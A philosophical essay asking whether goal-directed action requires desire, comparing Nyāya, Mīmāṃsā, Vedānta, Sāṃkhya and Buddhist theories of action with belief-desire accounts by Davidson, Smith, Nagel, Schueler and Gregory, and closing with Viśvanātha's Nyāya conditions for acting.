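# Does Goal-Directed Behaviour Require Desire? Indian Theories of Action, Belief-Desire Accounts and Trained AI Systems

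## Goal-directed behaviour and the Indian schools that analysed it

Behaviour is goal-directed when it is explained by an end it tends to bring about, as when a thirsty person walks to a well. Philosophers in Europe and India have long asked what else such behaviour requires, and in particular whether the person has to want something. Nearly every school in classical India took up the question, because desire was the usual explanation of action and many teachers told their pupils to get rid of it.

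The walk to the well has many effects. It raises dust, wears down the path, tires the legs and brings the walker to water, but only the last of these is its goal. A walk to a dry well is still a walk for water, so the goal can't simply be the result. Something about the walker has to make water the goal, and there are several candidates. The walker is aware of a well in that direction, thinks water will relieve thirst, wants to drink, makes an effort, and moves. The walker also tries another way round if the gate is shut, and stops if a friend turns up with a full jug. It isn't obvious that all of these are needed. Perhaps a person could know that there is water and that it would help, and go without any desire.

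The thesis under test is that all goal-directed behaviour involves a state that plays the part of desire. It is closely related to the Humean theory of motivation (after David Hume), which the *desire and motivation* topic page of PhilPapers, an index of philosophical research, describes roughly as the view that motivation always requires desire. Most modern scholars of Indian thought hold a similar view. Framarin (2009), in *Desire and Motivation in Indian Philosophy*, opposes their near-unanimous opinion that "desireless action", which many Indian texts treat as a mark of the liberated person, is a contradiction if taken literally.

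The thesis can mean at least three things. On a conceptual reading, having a goal already is having a desire, and anyone who says "she is going there for water, but in no sense does she want any" has misused the words. A single coherent case of a goal without a desire would refute this reading. On a causal reading, a distinct state of desire produces the behaviour. One can then ask what causes the desire, and whether something else, such as knowledge of a duty, could produce the behaviour instead. The interpretive reading is weaker and holds only that an observer can usefully attribute a desire to whatever has a goal. This is close to what Daniel Dennett calls the intentional stance, the strategy of predicting a system by treating it as rational and assigning it beliefs and desires. Finding no separate desire inside the system would refute the causal reading but not the interpretive one.

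### Thin and thick desire, serving and pursuing

The strength of the thesis also depends on what "desire" means. Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, takes a case from the philosopher Justin Gosling. A man who has worked all morning longs for a walk in the country. A note arrives from a depressed acquaintance who relies on his company, and he goes to sit with him instead, with a sinking heart. Afterwards he says that he did not want to visit his friend at all. An objector replies that he must have wanted to visit more than he wanted to walk, since nobody forced him. Both seem to be right, and Heathwood concludes that the word has two senses. In the behavioural sense, people want whatever they are disposed to try to get, and how strongly they want it depends on what they would choose. In the other sense, which he calls genuine attraction, people want only what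 appeals to them, so the man wanted the walk but not the visit.

Many philosophers have drawn a similar distinction. Schapiro (2014), in *What are Theories of Desire Theories of?*, separates a "substantive" sense of desire from a "placeholder" sense, and argues that a theory of desire in the placeholder sense is at bottom a theory of how to explain actions. The thesis relies most on a related distinction between thin and thick desire. Thin desire, which is roughly Schapiro's placeholder, is whatever state of an agent explains why it pursues an end. Thick desire is a distinct state, separate from cognition and effort, with its own causes and signs. It is broader than Heathwood's genuine attraction because it includes a wish without enthusiasm, provided that the wish is a different state from knowing and trying. Defining desire by its role does not settle whether it is a distinct state. Pettit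 (1998), in *Desire*, describes an account on which desire is whatever works with belief to produce action, and he then has to ask whether desire is an entirely different sort of state from belief.

In the thin sense, the thesis is very nearly true by definition. If the walker pursues water, some state of the walker explains the pursuit, and that state is the thin desire. If bare knowledge of water ahead could move people unaided, that knowledge would be the thin desire, so a philosopher who thinks knowledge alone can move us could still accept the thesis. Freschi, a scholar of Sanskrit philosophy, makes a similar point with an example from the American philosopher G. F. Schueler, who would much rather stay at home and read but goes to the parents' meeting at his child's school because he thinks he ought to. She writes that wanting in the thin sense is only a synonym for intentionality and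 almost neutral, while action can do without desire as passion.

Even the thin sense of desire rules some things out. On the simplest theory, to desire something is to be disposed to act so as to bring it about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) records the standard objection that a woman who tends to stutter would then have a desire to stutter. The usual repair adds belief, so that a person who desires something is disposed to do whatever she believes likely to bring it about. This avoids the stuttering objection but copes less well with an example of Warren Quinn's, which Heathwood also discusses. Quinn imagines a man in an odd functional state that disposes him to turn on any radio he sees to be off, though not in order to hear music or news. Heathwood allows that it may be hard to deny that this state is a desire, yet Quinn could not see how it gave the man any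 reason to turn on a radio.

Ends can also help explain processes that no agent carries out. While the thirsty person walks, the kidneys hold back water because bodies that saved water survived. This process serves an end, in the sense that it exists or persists because of what it brings about. The walker, by contrast, pursues an end, because the walker's own states direct the walk towards it. Both processes keep the body supplied with water, but only the walk changes course when the gate is shut. The distinction is not sharp, because hormones regulate the kidneys and a hormone level is a state of the body. Someone could therefore insist that the body's own states direct this process towards an end too. Anyone who accepts that has to decide whether the kidneys also have a desire, or whether pursuing an end takes more than regulation.

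### The schools and their reasons

Classical Indian philosophers came to these questions through ritual, the dispute over whether there is a self, and the hope of an end to suffering. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personhood in Classical Indian Philosophy* explains that most of them believed living beings are repeatedly reborn into lives full of suffering, and that liberation from this existence (mokṣa or nirvāṇa) is the highest goal. The exceptions were the Cārvākas, materialists who took death to be the end. An old statement of the link between desire and rebirth appears in the Bṛhadāraṇyaka Upaniṣad, one of the late Vedic texts on the self. It says, "A person here consists simply of desire," and adds that desire leads to resolve, resolve to action, and action to what the person becomes. If desire leads to action and action to another birth, then a theory of action also explains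 where the process leading to rebirth can be stopped.

Nyāya, whose name means a rule or method of reasoning, specialised in logic, debate and the theory of knowledge. Tradition attributes its root text, the Nyāya-sūtra, to Gautama. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analytic Philosophy in Early Modern India* dates the work to about 100 CE, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nyāya* dates it to about 200. The dates of the two great early commentators also vary between sources. Vātsyāyana wrote around 425 or 450 and Uddyotakara around 550 or 600, with Dasti and Phillips, in *Akṣapāda Gautama*, favouring the earlier date for each. The sister school, Vaiśeṣika, began with Kaṇāda's Vaiśeṣika-sūtra, from about 100 BCE, and set out to classify everything that exists. The two schools merged in the eleventh or twelfth century. In their common scheme, desire is a quality, and every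 quality must belong to a substance. Vātsyāyana uses this premise to prove that desire, aversion and knowledge belong to an unseen substance, the self, whose existence was the subject of a long dispute with the Buddhists.

Mīmāṃsā ("inquiry") authors studied the ritual part of the Vedas, scriptures they held to be eternal. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kumārila*, Jaimini composed the school's sūtras near the beginning of the first millennium, Śabara wrote the earliest commentary to survive complete in about 400, and Kumārila (about 660) and Prabhākara (about 700) founded its two rival branches. Early Mīmāṃsā authors, unlike most of their contemporaries, did not make liberation the ultimate aim. They wanted to know what the Vedas command and how a command can be a source of knowledge about something that does not exist yet. Their model sentence was "one desirous of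 heaven should perform the agnihotra sacrifice", the agnihotra being a fire offering. The sentence contains both a desire and a command, and Mīmāṃsā authors had to work out what each contributes to the performance of the sacrifice.

Vedānta, sometimes called the "later" Mīmāṃsā, treats the Upaniṣads as the definitive part of the Vedas. Its best-known thinker, Śaṅkara, was active around 710 and commented on the Brahma-sūtras. According to his Advaita, or "non-dual", version of the school, there is a single reality, Brahman, and each self is identical with it. On this view, desire and aversion belong to the mind, which is not the self, and people who want and act are mistaken about who they are.

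The main text of Sāṃkhya is the Sāṃkhya-kārikā of Īśvarakṛṣṇa, a short verse treatise from perhaps the fourth or fifth century. It divides the world into spirit (puruṣa), which is pure consciousness and does nothing, and nature (prakṛti), which is material and includes thinking and feeling as well as bodies. According to verse 21, the two unite so that spirit can perceive nature and be released, like a lame man riding on a blind man's shoulders. So nature works towards an end although it has no consciousness of its own. A philosopher who thinks that every end needs someone to want it must either dispute this account or find a desire in it.

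The Buddhists trace their teaching to the Buddha, who lived around the fifth century BCE. Their sources include his discourses, the analyses of mental factors called Abhidharma, and the later work of logicians such as Dignāga (about 480 to 540) and Dharmakīrti, a contemporary and opponent of Kumārila. They deny that there is a self and hold that wanting and acting take place without one. They also identify craving as the cause of suffering, so they have to explain why an awakened teacher, who has no craving left, still collects alms and instructs people.

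### Sūtras, commentaries and the words for desire

A sūtra is an aphorism short enough to memorise, and it is often too brief to understand on its own. Most of the philosophy is in the commentaries, and in the commentaries on those. In Nyāya-sūtra 1.1.5, for example, Gautama defines inference as a cognition "preceded by that", without saying what "that" refers to. Vātsyāyana takes it to be perception. Uddyotakara widens it to a cognition from any source of knowledge, which gives a different theory of inference. Kumārila, too, often revises Śabara while explaining him. An opinion attributed to a school may therefore be a sixth-century reading of a much older phrase, so it is safer to credit it to the commentator.

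Vātsyāyana also described a procedure for these texts: name a thing, define it by a mark that distinguishes it from everything else, then examine whether the mark fits. Later Nyāya authors named the two ways a definition can fail. It "over-covers" if it applies to things outside the class and "under-covers" if it misses some things inside it. A definition of goal-directed behaviour over-covers if it includes the stutter and under-covers if it excludes the reluctant parent at the school meeting.

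The English word "desire" hides a good deal of this work, because translators use it for several Sanskrit terms.

| Sanskrit term | Usual renderings | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| icchā | desire, wish | In Nyāya, a quality of the self, which cognition causes and which causes effort |
| kāma | desire, love, pleasure | The sacrificer's desire for heaven; the desire of which, in the Upaniṣad, a person consists |
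| rāga | attachment, attraction, craving | A defect in Nyāya; one of the three poisons in Buddhism |
| tṛṣṇā (Pali taṇhā) | thirst, craving | The clinging that, for Buddhists, causes suffering |
| chanda | wish, zeal | In Buddhist psychology, a wish to do something, good or bad |

Tṛṣṇā is also the ordinary word for thirst, so the person on the way to the well has it in an innocent sense. Rāga comes from a root that can mean "to colour", according to the glossary of 84000, a project that translates the Tibetan Buddhist canon. The terms overlap, but not always in the same way. Bhargav's *Jaina Ethics* reproduces a Nyāya list in which kāma and tṛṣṇā are both forms of rāga and both lead to misery, whereas in the Vedic command kāma qualifies a person to perform the sacrifice.

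In Nyāya, icchā comes first in the list of marks of the self in Nyāya-sūtra 1.1.10, while rāga comes first in the list of defects in 4.1.3. If a translator writes "desire" for both, Gautama seems to condemn all wanting, including the walker's wish for water. Translating them differently helps but doesn't remove the difficulty, because aversion (dveṣa) is in both lists under the same name. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Concept of Emotion in Classical Indian Philosophy* cites a passage in which Uddyotakara makes an exception for the desire for liberation, which he says does no harm and is even a precondition of liberation.

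Modern disputes also depend on the meaning of these words. Framarin (2008), in *Motivation in the Nyāyasūtra and Brahmasiddhi*, concedes that "desire" is the most natural translation of rāga in these two works, but leaves the word in Sanskrit for much of the paper. (The Brahmasiddhi is a Vedānta treatise by Maṇḍanamiśra.) He concludes that both Nyāya and Vedānta authors deny that the state English speakers call "desire" is necessary for action. He cites Tara Chatterjea, Roy Perrett and Jagat Pal, who hold that the orthodox tradition does make desire necessary. All four could be right if the other three mean thin desire and Framarin means something thicker.

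## Desire in belief-desire explanations

Ruth dreads the dentist. Last month an X-ray showed decay in one of her molars. The tooth doesn't hurt yet, but the dentist told her she would lose it without treatment. On the morning of the appointment she feels sick and thinks of cancelling, but she goes. When a friend asks whether she wanted to go, she says of course not. Most philosophers of action would still explain her trip by a desire and a belief.

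### Davidson's primary reasons

The American philosopher Donald Davidson gave this kind of explanation its standard modern form in his 1963 article "Actions, Reasons, and Causes". He held that whenever someone acts for a reason, she has a "pro attitude" towards actions of a certain kind and believes that what she is doing is an action of that kind. He called this pair a primary reason. Ruth is in favour of doing what will save her tooth, and she believes that keeping the appointment will save it. Davidson used "pro attitude" broadly to cover urges, cravings, moral views, long-standing goals and a sense of duty, so Ruth can have a pro attitude towards keeping the appointment and still hate going.

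Davidson also claimed that the primary reason causes the action. According to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, a chapter on the history of this idea, many philosophers at the time were convinced that reasons could not be causes. Davidson's main argument concerns people who have more than one reason to act. Suppose Ruth left an umbrella at the surgery last month and would like it back. She then has two primary reasons for going, and either would make sense of the trip. Yet she may have gone only to save her tooth. In that case, Davidson argued, the pair of attitudes about her tooth caused her to go and the pair about the umbrella did not. He thought his opponents had no good alternative account of the word "because" in "she went because she wanted to save her tooth".

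Speaks (2004), in *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*, lists the "logical connection" argument among the traditional objections. A cause has to be distinct from its effect, but wanting to do something seems conceptually tied to doing it. Davidson replied that such ties hold between descriptions, not between the events themselves. "The cause of the fire caused the fire" is a truism, but the fire still had a cause. Deviant causal chains are more of a problem. Wanting to save the tooth, and believing that this means the drill, might upset Ruth so much that she gets on the wrong bus, which happens to stop outside the surgery. Her attitudes would have caused her to arrive, but she wouldn't have arrived intentionally. The belief and desire must cause the action in the right way, and Davidson later despaired of saying exactly what that way is.

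In *Reasons, Desires and Intentional Actions*, Maria Alvarez (2008) objects to counting the desire as part of the agent's reason. On her view, Ruth's reason for going is that the treatment will save her tooth, not that she wants to save it. Someone who says "my reason for running was that I wanted to catch the train" could equally say that they ran in order to catch it, which states a goal. Framarin later relies on a distinction between goals and desires in reading the Bhagavad Gītā. Alvarez's point about reasons is sound, but it does little to undermine the thesis that action requires desire, because she accepts that the fact about the treatment moves Ruth only because Ruth wants to keep her tooth, and that this desire helps to explain why she went.

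More seriously, Davidson's account leaves open what sort of state a pro attitude is. If a sense of duty can be one, perhaps Ruth's conviction that she ought to look after her teeth is already the pro attitude, and she needs no further desire.

### Smith's argument

Michael Smith (1987), in *The Humean Theory of Motivation*, tried to close this gap with a short argument:

1. To have a motivating reason is, among other things, to have a goal.
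2. To have a goal is to be in a state that the world must fit.
3. To be in a state that the world must fit is to desire.

A motivating reason here is whatever psychological state explains why someone acted, whether or not it justifies the action. Explaining Ruth's trip this way means saying what she was after, since without a goal her trip would have been like sleepwalking. Her goal is to keep the tooth. *Reason and Desire* (Smith 1988) explains why no belief could amount to having that goal. If a belief's content doesn't fit the world, that is a ground for changing the belief, whereas if the content of Ruth's goal doesn't fit the world, because the tooth is rotting, that is a ground for doing something about the tooth. Her dread doesn't count against her having this desire, because for Smith a desire doesn't have to feel like anything in particular.

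The first two steps establish a desire only in the thin sense. If "desire" in the third step means any state that the world must fit, the conclusion follows, but a judgement that played this role would then be a desire too. Smith needs the stronger claim that no belief can play it. In 1988 he said the view that only desires can "seems plausible". *Humeans, anti-humeans, and motivation* (1987), Philip Pettit's reply to the original article, objects that Smith's arguments would not settle the central issue between the two sides. The argument depends on whether the difference between fitting the world and having the world fit you is clear enough to exclude beliefs from this role.

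### Defining direction of fit

The usual illustration comes from the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. A man goes shopping with a list, and a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the purchases don't match the man's list, the mistake is in what he did, but if they don't match the detective's record, the mistake is in the record. The list and the record might contain the same words and differ only in what should be corrected when there is a mismatch.

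In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Smith replaced the metaphor with a definition. A belief that *p* tends to disappear when the person has a perception with the content that not-*p*. A desire that *p* tends to survive that perception and disposes the person to bring it about that *p*. Let *p* be "all my teeth are sound". Before the X-ray, Ruth both believed and desired that *p*. When she saw the film, she stopped believing it but still desired it, and that desire now disposes her to have the molar filled.

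Sobel and Copp (2001), in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, call this an admirable attempt but argue that it fails. Smith uses the odd phrase "a perception with the content that not-*p*" because saying that Ruth *perceives that* a tooth is decayed would imply that she believes it, and he can't use belief to define belief. But a mere appearance is too weak. A driver who sees what look like puddles on a hot road has no tendency to stop thinking that the road is dry. Ruth might look at the dark patch on the film, think that the receptionist had mixed up two patients, and go on believing that her teeth were sound. The appearance would end her belief only if she took it to be accurate, and that is another belief.

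Smith's test also has counterexamples for both belief and desire. A man can be sure that it won't rain while admitting that the black clouds look like rain. A fair-weather football fan wants her team to win but stops wanting it when she sees the team losing. If the test were strict, it would not count the man's state as a belief or the fan's as a desire.

One response is to define beliefs and desires by how they *ought* to behave. Gregory (2012) favours this normative reading in *Changing direction on direction of fit*. Sobel and Copp had already raised two doubts about such readings. First, anyone who says that a belief is at fault when the world doesn't match it, but a desire isn't, has to explain why the belief is false and the desire merely unsatisfied, which is the difference the definition was meant to explain. Second, they think that a state falls under the norms for belief because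 it is a belief, not the other way round.

None of this shows that beliefs and desires are the same. Sobel and Copp expect a good theory to distinguish them by several roles at once, including the parts they play in inference. Even this view is awkward for Smith's argument, because a state could have some of the roles of a belief and some of a desire. Other critics go further. Lauria and Deonna (2017), in *Reconsidering Some Dogmas about Desires*, include among those dogmas the idea that the world should conform to our desires. Nanay (2022), in *Desires don't have desire-like direction of fit*, argues that mental imagery represents the goal of a desire, and that desires therefore lack this direction of fit, at least on one important understanding of it.

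### Nagel's motivated desires

In *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), Thomas Nagel conceded that a desire underlies every intentional act, but argued that this concession matters very little. Some desires, such as hunger, simply come over us. Others are "motivated", and we arrive at them by decision after deliberation. Suppose Ruth has no toothache but is moved by the prospect of losing a tooth next year. We may say that she wants to be well next year, but according to Nagel, we may say so just *because* the prospect moves her. The desire is a logically necessary condition of her being moved and need not be one of the causes. Similarly, a runner who wins a race must have finished ahead of the others, but nobody would call finishing ahead a cause of her victory.

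Pigden's *A Niggle at Nagel* traces how much other philosophers built on this passage. Philippa Foot concluded that "desire" in such contexts indicates "a motivational direction and nothing more". John McDowell held that the agent's belief about her interests can motivate her on its own, and Jonathan Dancy extended the treatment to all desires. Pigden thinks the argument fails. If John is a son, it follows that he has or has had parents, yet his parents were among the causes of his existence. Similarly, we can infer Ruth's desire from her acting as she did, but this is no evidence that the desire played no part in causing her action.

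Pigden is right about the inference. But neither the parallel with sons nor the parallel with the race settles whether the desire was a cause. Which comparison fits depends on what a desire is. Pigden proposes that a desire for some state of affairs is the ground of a complex disposition to do whatever else one believes would bring it about and to want obstacles out of the way. Suppose Ruth sets out for the dentist because she believes that going would save her tooth, but finds the surgery shut because of a burst pipe. She has this kind of desire to save the tooth if she then looks for another dentist, and lacks it if she has no inclination to try anything else. Pigden thinks that someone who lacked it would be psychologically weird and perhaps deeply irrational, but could exist. He therefore rejects the conceptual claim that Nagel had granted, that acting on such a belief always implies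 a desire for the end.

Smith replies differently to Nagel, arguing that a *motivated* desire must have a motive, that a motive must embody a goal, and that no belief can do so. He allows, however, that beliefs might produce a desire without being its motive. Someone who believes that *p*, and that if *p* then *q*, may come to believe that *q*, and nobody would call the first two beliefs her motives for the third. Ruth's judgement about next year might produce her desire in this way, with no earlier desire behind it. Alternatively, every fully rational person might have a standing desire for her own future good, and Ruth might have derived her desire to go from that. Smith discusses the same two options for altruism, finds little to choose between them, and calls the issue "simply indeterminate" at present. So the Humean theory, as he defends it, requires Ruth to have a desire when she sets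 out, but not to have had one before she thought about her teeth.

### Schueler's two senses

In *Desire* (1995), G. F. Schueler separates pro attitudes from "desires proper", much as Heathwood separates the behavioural sense of desire from genuine attraction. Schueler holds that people can act intentionally without any desire proper to do so, as in his example of a parent who reluctantly goes to a school meeting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy groups him with philosophers who hold that people moved by a desire enjoy its object or look forward to it eagerly, while people moved only by a judgement of what is good need not. Alvarez similarly gives going to the dentist as an example of something people "want" only in the weak sense.

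A defender of thick desire has a good answer to the plain version of the dentist case. Ruth finds nothing appealing in the visit, but she may find it appealing to keep her teeth, and she goes to the dentist as a means to that end. The case is therefore a counterexample only to the claim that anyone who acts has a thick desire for the act itself.

A small change makes the case harder. Suppose that Ruth is going through a low spell in which nothing appeals to her, not even keeping her teeth. She has made the dental appointment because she thinks that people ought to look after themselves. On the morning of the appointment, the surgery rings to cancel. She is relieved, but she books again for Thursday. Booking again shows that she is still pursuing the end. Her relief suggests that she wants the visit only in the thin sense, and her low spell suggests that the same is true of its result.

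The defender can say that Ruth must want to do what she ought, or to avoid feeling guilty. This may be true, but we would then expect some evidence of it, such as a pang at the thought of staying at home or some satisfaction afterwards. If there is no such evidence, and the defender still attributes the desire to her because she went, he is using "desire" only in the thin sense. No case could then count against his claim, but it tells us only that something in Ruth explains her going. Many arguments for the necessity of desire look stronger than they are because they establish only this much and then conclude that the agent had some further state besides her judgement.

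### Beliefs that are also desires

Some philosophers think that certain states, called "besires", have both the direction of fit of a belief and that of a desire. On Smith's definition, no state could have both with respect to the same content, because the same perception would have to tend to make it disappear and tend to make it persist. But a state could have them with respect to different contents. Suppose Ruth believes that she has a reason to have the molar treated. Seeing that the molar is untreated does not remove this belief, which disposes her to get the molar treated. Learning that the X-ray belonged to another patient would remove it. The state behaves like a desire with respect to the treatment and like a belief with respect to the reason.

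Alex Gregory develops this idea in *Desire as Belief* (2021), holding that to desire something is just to believe that one has a reason to bring it about. He argues that only desires motivate and that beliefs about one's own reasons can motivate, so these beliefs are desires. If he is right, every motivated action involves a desire, but Smith was wrong to think that no belief could be a desire. On his view, Ruth did want to go, and when she denied it she was perhaps reporting a desire not to go.

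A review of *Desire as Belief* in *Mind* supports the objection with the example of Kunal, who is exhausted and doesn't much want to help at a soup kitchen, but thinks he has most reason to and goes. Readers who don't already accept that only desires motivate will say that his belief moved him and that he had no matching desire, or too weak a one. The reviewer has more confidence in the reverse case. A hot and thirsty man feels drawn to drink from a vat of creamy red paint that reminds him of a strawberry smoothie, though he knows it would taste awful and is certain he has no reason to drink it. If his inclination is a desire, and desires are beliefs about reasons, then he believes he has a reason to drink the paint while being certain that he has none. Ruth may be in a similar position when she still wants to get out of the chair after the injection has worked and she knows that nothing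 will hurt.

In *Desire-as-belief and evidence sensitivity*, McCormack (2023) also argues that Gregory overestimates how far desires respond to evidence, and prefers to see desires as quasi-perceptual appearances of value. An appearance can persist even when one knows it is false, as with the puddles. Others have recently defended the idea that desires can be right or wrong about something. Gregory (2026), in a review of *The Epistemology of Desire and the Problem of Nihilism*, describes Allan Hazlett's case for giving desires accuracy conditions. Looking back on *The Moral Problem* in 2024, Smith was still convinced that Hume was right about the nature of motivation.

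David Lewis found a formal problem for a related view, that a rational person desires something exactly as strongly as she believes it to be good. Let *T* be the proposition that Ruth has the treatment, and *G* the proposition that having it would be good. *V(T)* is the strength of her desire for *T*, on a scale from 0 to 1, and *P* gives her degrees of belief. The view requires that *V(T)* = *P(G)*. In the decision theory Lewis uses, *V(T)* is the average value of the ways *T* might turn out, weighted by their probability given *T*. Learning that *T* is true therefore does not change *V(T)*. On this view, then, *P(G* given *T)* = *P(G)*, which means that *T* and *G* are probabilistically independent.

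The view must also hold after Ruth learns other things. Suppose she thinks that *G* might be true and that *T* and *G* might both be false, and then learns only that at least one of them is true. Her degree of belief in *G* rises to *P*(*G*) / *P*(*T* or *G*). Her degree of belief in *G* given *T* does not change, because *T* already implies "*T* or *G*". The two propositions are no longer independent, so the equation fails. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes several attempts to reformulate the view to avoid this problem, along with doubts about whether decision theory formalises the right things. The argument does not obviously apply to Gregory's own version, because he ties the strength of a desire to how weighty the person believes her reason to be, not to how probable she thinks it is that something is good.

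### What would decide the matter

Ruth's trip can't settle the dispute, because Davidson, Smith, Nagel and Gregory can all explain it. An observer who takes up Dennett's intentional stance can also attribute a desire to her without choosing between them. To choose, one needs a theory of action that describes desire independently of the behaviour it explains, including what causes a desire and how to recognise one without relying on the fact that its owner acted.

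It would also need pairs of cases in which the judgement is the same but the desire differs. Suppose two patients have seen the same sort of X-ray and agree that treatment would save the tooth and that they have good reason to get it. One goes for treatment and the other stays in bed. Smith can say that the second patient lacks a desire. Gregory, who allows that a soldier may judge that he has most reason to charge and feel no motivation to do it, can say that the second patient has the belief but something has blocked its usual effect. A theory that favours Smith must therefore identify what the second patient lacks, and show that tiredness or fear isn't just blocking a judgement that would otherwise have been enough. It must also distinguish a lack of desire from a lack of effort, since people sometimes stay in bed even though they very much want to get up.

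Finally, the theory must give us a way to tell whether Ruth has a desire during her low spell, and we must be able to apply it before anyone knows whether she will book again. If the evidence shows that she has no desire and she still books for Thursday, then someone can pursue an end without desire in the thick sense.

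## Cognition, desire and effort in Nyāya

Nyāya authors identify a desire by its causes as well as its effects, so they can ask whether Ruth has one before she acts. In their account, cognition causes desire, desire causes effort, and effort causes bodily movement. Vātsyāyana describes this sequence in his commentary on Nyāya-sūtra 3.2.34. In Jha's translation, *Gautama's Nyayasutras*, a person cognises one thing as a source of pleasure and another as a source of pain. He then desires to obtain the first and get rid of the second, and makes an effort accordingly.

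The cognition doesn't have to be true to prompt action. The St Andrews Encyclopaedia of Theology's *The Nyāya School of Indian Philosophy* gives the example of a thirsty person who sees a liquid, cognises "this is water" and drinks it. If the drink quenches the thirst, the drinker infers that the cognition was correct. This inference comes after the act, so it can't have prompted it. The same person would walk towards a mirage just as they would towards a lake, and would discover the mistake only on arrival.

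Aversion complicates the thesis that all goal-directed behaviour involves desire. Praśastapāda, the main early commentator of the Vaiśeṣika school, holds in *Padarthadharmasamgraha and Nyayakandali* that voluntary effort arises from desire or from aversion, which are different qualities of the self. A man who jumps back from a snake might then have no desire (icchā). Vātsyāyana avoids this result by saying that someone who cognises a source of pain *desires* to be rid of it. On either view, the man has a desire in the thin sense.

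Effort precedes movement. Vātsyāyana calls it "activity", and a later commentary that Jha cites explains that he means action undertaken to get or avoid something, not motion as such. Freschi (2020), in *Maṇḍana’s intellectual theory of motivation*, makes a similar point about pravṛtti, a common Sanskrit word for activity. In her example, people who know about an ice-cream shop are ready to go there when an accident prevents them. They have already undertaken the trip, though nobody has seen them move.

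Bodily movement belongs to a different category. According to Freschi (2009), Vaiśeṣika authors describe both intentional actions and mere movements as movements of atoms. They distinguish the two only by their causes, since effort produces intentional actions while material causes produce mere movements. A leg may therefore swing in exactly the same way whether its owner is walking or someone has knocked it.

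### One knower, desirer and agent

Vātsyāyana's passage is part of an argument about what these states belong to. His opponents assign cognition to the self but desire, aversion, effort, pleasure and pain to an internal organ, a view that resembles the Sāṃkhya division between pure consciousness and an active material mind. He replies that cognising, desiring and acting "have one and the same Agent". He says we are aware of this in ourselves and infer it in other people.

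The reply has some force. If one person knew where the well was and another was thirsty, neither would set out for it until they had spoken to each other. But this shows only that whatever has the desire must have access to the knowledge. The opponents can say that it does, because the internal organ and the self work together in a way that two strangers do not.

Vātsyāyana also argues from rebirth. He holds that the body, the senses and the mind are like instruments, acting only when the self's effort drives them. If they were the real agents, the self would enjoy or suffer in its next life the results of deeds it had not done. An opponent who accepts rebirth and moral responsibility has to answer this argument, but a materialist can ignore it.

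Vātsyāyana argues against the materialist that if consciousness belonged to matter, each particle of earth or water in a man would have its own cognition, desire and effort, and the man would be a crowd of knowers. In a note, Jha considers the reply that matter might become conscious only as part of a human body, just as grains of barley intoxicate only as part of a drink. He answers that once the drink is made, every particle of it has the power to intoxicate, so every particle of the body would still be a knower. This answer isn't convincing, because some properties belong only to an arrangement of parts, just as notes make a tune only together.

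The claim that there is one subject is more plausible than the claim that this subject is an immaterial self. An end is a person's own only if the desire for it and the cognition of the means are connected closely enough to guide what they do. Buddhists accept this but deny that it requires a self.

### Viśvanātha's conditions for acting

Vātsyāyana does not explain why people often know about a source of pleasure and do nothing. Later Nyāya authors added the missing conditions. In the seventeenth century, Viśvanātha put them into a few verses of his Bhāṣāpariccheda, a manual of the school's categories, and discussed them in his commentary. Roer's *Bhasha Pariccheda* translates the verses and includes the Sanskrit commentary.

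Viśvanātha begins with desire for a result. He holds that the only ultimate results are happiness and freedom from unhappiness, and that merely cognising either is enough to make a person desire it. He defines such a result as something that a person wants to have in himself once he knows of it, which means that the desire for it does not depend on another desire. People come to desire anything else by cognising it as a means to something they want.

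This looks like egoism. In a note, Roer includes relieving someone else's unhappiness, along with eating, among the secondary objects of desire. Viśvanātha is less strict about offerings to the dead, allowing that the result may be the ancestors' pleasure, which occurs in them and not in the person who makes the offering. But that is an exception to the general rule that a rite benefits its performer, and it does not change his definition of an ultimate result.

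He then describes the desire to act (cikīrṣā), whose object is an action considered as something to bring about by one's own effort. A hungry cook wants food and wants cooking to happen, but he also thinks, "I shall bring about the cooking by my effort." Roer counts this as a third sort of desire, after desire for results and desire for means. The Sanskrit commentary first names only those two and then defines the desire to act. The shorter list makes sense, since an act that a person wants to do for the sake of something else is also a means.

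The conditions can be put as a schema. A person forms a desire to do an act if:

1. she cognises the act as something she can now bring about by her own effort;
2. she cognises it as a means to something she now wants (means-cognition); and
3. she does not cognise it as a means to something to which she is strongly averse.

For this desire to result in effort, she must also perceive the materials, which for a sacrifice include clarified butter, wood and rice. Goswami (2014), in *Nyaya-Vaisheshika categories (Study)*, lists the same causes of active effort: the desire to act, the cognitions that the act is feasible and that it produces something desirable, and perception of the material.

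Viśvanātha's example for the third condition is food mixed with honey and poison. The honey makes eating the food a means to pleasure, and anyone could eat it, but a person who knows about the poison has no desire to. His example for the first condition is rain. A farmer may want rain badly but has no desire to *make* it rain, because he doesn't think he can. *Mimamsa interpretation of Vedic Injunctions (Vidhi)* illustrates the same condition with the example of touching the moon.

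| Case | Within her power? | Means to something she wants now? | Does she see a greater harm? | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hungry person and a good meal | Yes | Yes | No | Desire to eat, then effort |
| The same meal, which she knows contains poison | Yes | Yes | Yes | No desire to eat it |
| The moon | No | Yes | No | A wish, but no desire to act |
| A good meal after she has eaten her fill | Yes | No | No | No desire to eat |

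If she doesn't know the meal is poisoned, however, she meets all three conditions and eats it. The schema concerns what she thinks about the act, so the real harm doesn't affect whether she eats until she cognises it.

### Harm as an obstacle

The third condition is stated as the absence of a cognition. Viśvanātha reports that others instead require a person to cognise that the act will bring no greater harm, and they count this cognition among the causes of her desire to act. He doubts this because, he says, someone who has the other two cognitions and never thinks of harm forms the desire without delay. For example, most people eat their lunch without first judging that it is safe.

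The obstacle version fits ordinary eating better than the stricter view does. A defender of the stricter view might answer that people take the safety of lunch for granted, but in Nyāya a cognition is an event that occurs at a particular time, and someone can take a thing for granted without any such event.

Viśvanātha's verses treat the cognition of harm as an obstacle, but later in the commentary, arguing against the rival account of the Mīmāṃsā author Prabhākara, he makes freedom from greater harm part of what the agent cognises. There, people are moved by the cognition that an act is within their power and is a means to something wanted that brings no greater harm. He evidently considered this formulation acceptable too. He also records the opinion that the obstacle is strong aversion itself, not the cognition that causes it.

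Harm has a causal role under either choice. In the commentary's opening discussion of why authors begin their books with a prayer, Viśvanātha counts the absence of an obstacle among the causes of an effect. The dispute is over whether the person must have a thought about harm or only lack one.

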